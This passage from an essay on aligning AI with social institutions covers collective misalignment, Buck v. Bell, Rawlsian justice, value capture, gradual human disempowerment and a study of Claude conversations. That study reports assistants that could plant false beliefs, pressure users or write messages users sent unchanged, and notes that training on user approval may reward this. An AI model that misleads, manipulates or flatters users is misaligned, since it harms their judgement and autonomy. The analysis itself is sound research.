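The quality of the members still matters, however. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings, and the committee would have rejected the tool if it had voted on approval. So alignment can carry over from members to groups when the members are good enough or the rules suit them. Even so, good parts can combine badly, just as sound beams can make an unsound bridge, which is why engineers design the joints carefully.

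Großmann's argument also depends on applying alignment to groups, because a researcher needs a standard for the collective to show that aligned agents produced a misaligned one. His argument therefore supports extending the concept from machines to organisations, although he doubts that anyone could ever certify that a collective is aligned.

He usefully adds that people applying the standard should fix the target in advance, much as a court deciding a negligence case asks what someone could have known at the time. If every bad result counted as misalignment, the term would explain nothing. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did great harm, it would be odd to say that the system had been misaligned from the start. It would be just as odd to call a hospital misaligned because it closed half-empty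 wards a year before an epidemic that nobody could have foreseen.

The condition is hardest to meet for a whole society. Owners, regulators and customers can judge a company partly from outside, but only a society's own members can judge it, and its institutions influence what they want. Großmann calls one version of this problem *performative target shift*, in which AI systems change the values by which people will later judge them. For example, people who use AI agents every day may become more willing to let them act on their own. Someone could keep the target constant by recording what people valued before the systems arrived, but people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds.

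### Evidence that would settle it

Part of this dispute is about words, and no experiment will show whether a company really has intentions or only behaves as if it does. But the claim that alignment belongs to the structure as well as to its members makes predictions that researchers could check.

Staff turnover would provide one test of whether a company has an aim of its own. Over twenty years, a company may replace its managers and nearly all its employees. If it still pursues the same aim by new means, in ways we would not have predicted from the newcomers' own wishes, there is good reason to treat the aim as the company's. If the aim changes with each chief executive, it would be simpler to attribute it to the chief executives.

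Researchers could also run a version of Shen and colleagues' experiment with people. They could ask volunteers what they think of various ways to increase a bank's profits, then assign them at random to write a proposal alone, in a team where everyone reads the whole brief, or in a team where each person sees only one part of it. If the teams with divided work regularly wrote proposals that most of their members had called unacceptable beforehand, the finding would apply to people too. If only the AI teams did this, the cause would more likely be something about the models.

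Institutional logics need a different test. Two groups of analysts could independently read the records of the same universities and judge whether each one's professional logic was hybrid or hijacked. Researchers could then wait for a budget cut and see which universities protected their teaching. If the two groups agreed, and their judgments predicted the results better than interviews with individual managers did, that would be evidence that the logics explain something the managers' own aims do not.

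Nobody is likely to find hidden goals in markets or languages, so the question is whether calling them aligned or misaligned is useful. Economists can already describe pollution or polarisation as an externality and propose taxing it. Suppose one group of housing officials starts by asking what a housing market is for, while another only adds up externalities. If both groups recommend the same rules, talking about alignment adds little. But if the first group notices a problem the second missed, such as families who can afford a flat but have to move every year, and its rules let more of them stay, that is a practical reason to call a market misaligned even though it has no goals.

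## Whether institutions are good and stable enough to follow

Even if people agreed on what a court or a hospital values, they would still have to decide whether an AI system should serve those values. In 1924, Virginia passed a law that allowed doctors at state institutions to sterilise residents whom officials judged to have a hereditary mental defect. Officials chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in one of these institutions, as the test case. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and a doctor then sterilised her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, compared the operation to compulsory vaccination and praised the law's procedural safeguards, including residents' right to appeal. Virginia kept the law until 1974.

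Virginia's elected legislature, the U.S. Supreme Court and many respected doctors all supported forced sterilization. A scheduling program that followed the law and accepted medical opinion in Virginia in 1927 would have booked the operations.

Gabriel argues that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe, because they could be mistaken. People in the past accepted many serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality because people today may also be mistaken. This warning is hard to act on, because if a system departs from institutions whenever its designers think the institutions are wrong, everyone else has to trust the designers' moral judgement, which following institutions was supposed to avoid.

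### Following the purpose or the legitimate authority

A system could follow an institution's purpose rather than its members' conduct. In Seumas Miller's theory, medicine provides a collective good that everyone in the community has a right to. Carrie Buck belonged to that community, and sterilizing her did nothing for her health, so a system that followed medicine's purpose would have refused to book the operation.

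As Holmes's comparison with vaccination shows, the law's supporters thought they were serving public health. They were wrong about heredity, and better science would have removed much of their case. But whether doctors may harm one patient to benefit other people depends on a principle about rights, which the idea of health alone doesn't supply.

Purposes also conflict. Suppose police are looking for a man who stabbed someone and probably cut his own hand. They ask a hospital's AI records system for the name of everyone the hospital treated for hand injuries that night, and the law allows the hospital to answer but doesn't require it to. If the system follows medicine's purpose, it will refuse, because injured people may stay away if they think the hospital will report them. If it follows the purpose of policing, it will hand over the list, because the man may attack someone else. Someone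 could try to estimate which choice would save more lives, but that means weighing the two purposes against each other, and neither purpose provides a way to do that.

Perhaps the system should follow only *legitimate* institutions, those with the right to decide for people, even when some of those people think the decision is wrong. A person who loses a fair trial may still have a duty to obey the court. Requiring legitimacy would rule out the orders of a military junta, and it explains part of what went wrong in Virginia, where the voting rules excluded most Black citizens and many poor white ones. The historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck's own lawyer had served on the institution's board and barely contested the case.

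But critics can't call an institution illegitimate every time it reaches a bad result, or the test would add nothing to their opinion of the result. Even if every adult in Virginia had voted, a majority might have passed the same law, because the people it targeted were few and unpopular. Legitimate authority therefore needs limits, such as rights that no majority can remove.

In the hospital case, both institutions are legitimate. Legal systems can resolve a conflict between them because a court can hear both sides and make an order, which is a big advantage of law over custom. But this works only when a third body has authority over both parties, and there may be no such body if the hospital keeps its records in another country, where the law forbids disclosure.

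### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel asks how people who disagree about morality could choose principles for AI without some imposing their views on the rest. One possibility is an *overlapping consensus*, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for an agreement that people accept for different reasons. For example, a believer might oppose torture because life is sacred, and an atheist because it causes suffering.

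The simplest way to use this idea would be to align each system with the principles of justice that its society accepts. Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point, because some societies support oppressive practices, decent societies disagree with one another, and a global technology may be as hard to divide by country as the internet. He therefore looks to human rights, which people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended. Rights against violence have wide support but give a system little guidance on what to pursue, and the rights that give more guidance, such as those to health care or education, have less support.

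Another possibility is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe. He suggests they might also want it to leave room for human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out.

He also considers voting and public debate. A vote can give a principle legitimacy that the veil can't, because it shows that people have actually accepted the principle, not just that they would. But somebody still has to decide who votes and in what forum, and people may disagree about that too.

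The veil of ignorance gives the best answer to the Virginia case, since anyone who might turn out to be Carrie Buck would have a strong reason to reject the law. But the veil is a thought experiment, so its results depend on who runs it. A eugenicist in 1927 could have imagined people accepting a small risk of sterilisation in return for what he thought would be a healthier population.

In the hospital case, people behind the veil would not know whether they were the patient, the attacker or his next victim. They might agree that the hospital should answer questions about a named suspect if a judge approves, but should not hand over a list of everyone with a cut hand. This rule is more useful than either purpose alone. Reasonable people could still disagree about how much danger justifies a wider search, and would probably have to vote on it.

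### The basic structure of society

In a later essay, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel argues that technology now partly makes up what Rawls called the *basic structure* of society, the way its main institutions, such as the constitution, the courts and the economy, together distribute rights, opportunities and wealth. Rawls thought that principles of justice apply above all to this structure. Its institutions affect people's lives from birth, and people can hardly opt out of them. When a court or a welfare office uses AI, the AI helps determine what people receive, so the principles that apply to the institution also apply to the AI.

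On this view, a welfare office's AI system has to meet the standard that a *just* welfare office would meet, even if the actual office doesn't. Gabriel asks for public justification, respect for citizens' rights, and fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. These principles don't apply in the same way to an AI opponent in a chess game.

Considering the worst off can change which system an office should choose. Suppose 90% of claimants have regular jobs and the poorest 10% have irregular work.

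| | Regular work | Irregular work | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 days | 60 days | 10.5 days |
| System B | 10 days | 20 days | 11 days |

System A has the shorter average wait, but an office that gave priority to the poorest would choose B. Rawls meant this priority for the basic structure of society as a whole, so applying it to one piece of software extends his view. If the government sent the poorest claimants emergency payments while they waited, System A might be acceptable.

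Medicine and the police both belong to the basic structure, so both must satisfy the same principles. In the hospital case, this gives people a common standard for comparing the two institutions' claims, although it doesn't make the comparison easy.

### How technology changes values

Principles that people chose fairly can still go out of date. In *Understanding technology-induced value change*, van de Poel (2022) points out that sustainability was not yet a major value when engineers designed today's energy systems. He summarises a paper he wrote with the philosopher Olya Kudina, which follows John Dewey in treating values as tools for dealing with moral problems. People use values from earlier experience to notice what matters in a new situation and decide what to do. If their immediate reaction conflicts with those values, they have to think again, and the values may change.

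*Value Alignment and Social Institutions* discusses the *right to be forgotten* as one of its cases. It suggests that the internet began with an ideal of remembering and storing everything. Then people saw that, for example, a teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photo showing bottles of alcohol. At first they objected to particular incidents, but around 2014 court cases against Google made the shift away from that ideal more general and lasting.

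Van de Poel and Kudina call this *value adaptation*, because people applied the new judgement to later situations. They contrast it with the reaction to Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. People who felt uneasy around the glasses developed more specific ideas of privacy for that device, but the general value of privacy stayed the same. They see sustainability as a third case, a new value with no predecessor.

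The right to be forgotten may not have involved a change in values. People may always have thought that someone should be able to leave a foolish evening behind, and perhaps the internet only made this harder. For a designer, the distinction matters less than it might seem, because a search engine that kept treating every old photo as acceptable to show would have conflicted with people's values either way. Van de Poel suggests designing AI systems so that people can adjust them later, but somebody would still have to decide which changes to accept.

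Some changes in shared values follow attention more than reasons. Miao and Pesch (2026), in *Shaping Shared Values*, study how values become shared through *agenda-setting*, the process that determines which issues people notice. Media coverage sets the agenda at three levels, by making an issue prominent, stressing one aspect of it, or connecting it with other issues. Reports on battery recycling, for instance, may link environmental benefits to economic ones. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the media covered climate change much less. A system that learned society's priorities from the news would have ranked climate change lower, although the reasons to care about it had not weakened.

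Miao and Pesch note that the shared values behind a technology often reflect the views of powerful groups more than those of the people it affects. They want agreements that people reach through an open procedure and can revise. They also point out that performance figures, such as reliability scores, influence how people assess a technology. The makers of an AI system often choose which figures to publish, so they partly control the standard by which others judge it.

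### When a measure replaces the value

A man buys a step counter because he wants to be healthy and enjoys walking. A year later he paces his kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps, and he has stopped swimming because the counter doesn't work in water. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person with rich values adopts a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it guide their decisions in place of the original values.

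This differs from the case of the mechanic who neglected honest diagnosis because her employer paid only for repairs. She might have known that she was doing a bad job. If she had come to believe that a good mechanic is one who completes many repairs, that would be value capture. A better-designed bonus would fix the first problem, but after value capture she might see no reason to want one.

*The message hidden within the pattern*, a 2026 paper from Lingnan University, uses Nguyen's idea to describe a *reverse alignment problem*. To bring machines and people into agreement, engineers can try to make machines respond to complicated human values, or people can simplify their values until machines can satisfy them. The paper argues that people are already simplifying their values, often without noticing, by adopting the versions that machines can measure.

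This could happen in a university that uses a program to mark essays. Suppose the program gives high marks to essays with a clear structure. Students learn to write such essays, and new teachers learn to mark by checking the program's marks. After some years, the teachers and the program agree almost perfectly. This may be because the program has learned what makes a good essay, or because the teachers have forgotten. A test of alignment that compared only their current marks would give the same score in both cases.

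Simple measures don't always capture the people who use them. The step counter might get someone walking who otherwise never would, and he might ignore it once he had the habit. We can tell whether it has captured him by what he does when walking more would harm his health, for example when a doctor tells him to rest his knee.

### Whether institutions would still need people

Value capture affects what people want from their institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks whether institutions would still have a reason to provide what people want. The paper calls a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and doesn't claim that such a system is just. Its argument has six steps.

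1. The economy, culture and the state broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some incentives already reward harm to people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
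5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying.
6. If all of them drift away from people at once, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to feed themselves.

The second step is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook the need for human labour because every society has needed it. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of the spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An official can use discretion when a rule would be cruel, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd.

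An example with invented figures shows how this need can protect people. A government spends 10 on schools, and the pupils later earn more and pay an extra 15 in tax. Even ministers who cared only about revenue would fund the schools, because the government would gain 5. If AI did most of the work, the extra tax might be only 3. Funding the schools would then lose the government 7, so the pupils would have to rely on voters or on the ministers' consciences.

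Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which depend less on taxing their citizens because they have income from sources such as oil. These states can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway has prospered from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

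*Position* (2026), which also makes the comparison with rentier states, recommends that governments tax the tokens (small units of text) that AI models process, and that they do so before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The revenue could replace lost wages, but it would also give the state an income that doesn't depend on its people's work, which is the worrying feature of rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy would serve people only as long as the state did.

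All of this can happen even if AI systems obey every instruction. Companies replace staff because their rivals do, and countries automate their armies because their neighbours might. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the point to institutions in general. Once they treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck, they have a reason to remove it, even without malice. This is plausible for processing invoices but less so for criminal trials, where people might refuse to accept a verdict that nobody had taken the time to consider.

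### Who would lose power

Sceptics mostly accept that people's labour could lose its value, but they dispute what would follow. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes whose author calls them very rough, points out that people would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. People's spending would also still determine which films and books succeed, even if AI made them.

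The author therefore predicts that power would concentrate in a few people. The leaders of the main AI companies and of the most powerful countries could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and there are few enough of them to strike a deal. He guesses that a world in which *everyone* loses power, despite well-aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

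This is a serious objection to the sixth step of the argument, because Kulveit and colleagues don't explain in much detail how the last powerful people would lose control. They could reply that formal ownership isn't the same as control. British ministers act in the King's name, but he doesn't decide what they do. But the monarchy lost that power through a civil war and a revolution, so it is a poor example of people losing control without noticing.

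The sceptical forecast is little comfort to anyone who wants institutions to set the standard for AI, because even under that forecast, states might lose their incentive to serve most citizens. A court or welfare office that answered to a few hundred owners would be a bad guide to what everyone else was owed.

Marginal Revolution's blog post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) is more optimistic. It questions whether humans were ever in control, and argues that society seldom gangs up on a single person even though that person has almost no bargaining power against everyone else. It also considers AI systems in China and America unlikely to conspire with each other, and so expects checks and balances to last. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only many separate decisions to replace people, not a conspiracy. And an individual is safe partly because the laws that protect her also protect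 the people who run things. If officials and employers no longer needed anyone like her, that protection might weaken.

People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese state's control of the economy could each produce a different future from the United States', which makes a single, worldwide loss of power less likely. The forecast itself could also change the outcome, because people who expect to lose control have a reason to organise.

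This rightly corrects any account in which people simply watch. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI might remove that need. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of the Luddites' revolt were often short-lived. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, while most employers still depend on their staff. Differences between countries may also offer less protection than they seem to. If the countries that automate most become the richest and best armed, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the others will face pressure to copy them.

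### Evidence from conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They count a person as *situationally disempowered* if her beliefs are false, her judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her the land is scrub, pressure her into putting the economy first, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

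The researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, so they mostly measured the *potential* for such effects. Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, which concerned false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or health. In some conversations the assistant wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send unchanged. Some users later regretted this and said things like "it wasn't me".

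In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of person who gives feedback may have changed. Users also approved of conversations with this potential more often than average. This is the most worrying result, because developers who train a model on users' approval could unintentionally make the problem worse. It resembles value capture, with a thumbs-up replacing the user's considered judgement.

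Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic and the other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so all four had a stake in the findings. The low rates are mildly reassuring about individual users but very weak evidence about institutions, since a ministry could hand over its decisions to AI even if every official's private chats were harmless. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two, in which teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work expressed the people's values less well.

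### When AI changes the institutions that judge it

British members of parliament already appear to use AI assistants to write speeches, according to Sharma and colleagues. If this goes far enough, a legislature that approves an AI system may be using ideas it got from that system. Its approval would then be weaker evidence that the system serves people well.

Circles like this are common and often harmless. Teachers, for example, influence the students who later evaluate them, but the evaluations are still useful because students also learn from parents, friends and other teachers. The circle becomes dangerous when the same few AI systems influence all of these sources, because nobody can then check one against another. Kulveit and colleagues admit that, for many social systems, people lack an outside reference point for measuring alignment.

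The university in the earlier example could create a partial reference point by keeping old essays. Suppose the teachers and the marking program agreed on 700 of 1,000 essays in the first year, and now agree on 950 of 1,000 new ones. The university could ask its present teachers to mark the original 1,000 without seeing the old marks. If they give the program's original marks, the teachers have moved towards the program. If they give their predecessors' marks, and an updated program now agrees with them, the program has improved. Teachers can have good reasons to change their minds, so the university should also check whether graduates can write something that persuades a reader who has never used the program.

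For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would measure how much people rely on AI, not how much influence they have lost. For example, a minister might use AI to draft every letter and still get exactly the policy she wants.

Researchers could get better evidence by recording how often a new government manages to reverse a policy that AI systems administer, and how long it takes. They could also compare regions as taxes on AI replace taxes on wages. The claim that institutions served people partly because they needed them would gain support if schools and civil rights declined first where the state depended least on its workers, but it would look much weaker if they held up there for many years.

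The same records could help decide between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics. If company owners and heads of government could still get AI-run policies changed but ordinary voters could not, power would have become concentrated, as the sceptical notes predict. If owners and leaders also kept failing to get them changed, the case for a general loss of human control would be much stronger.
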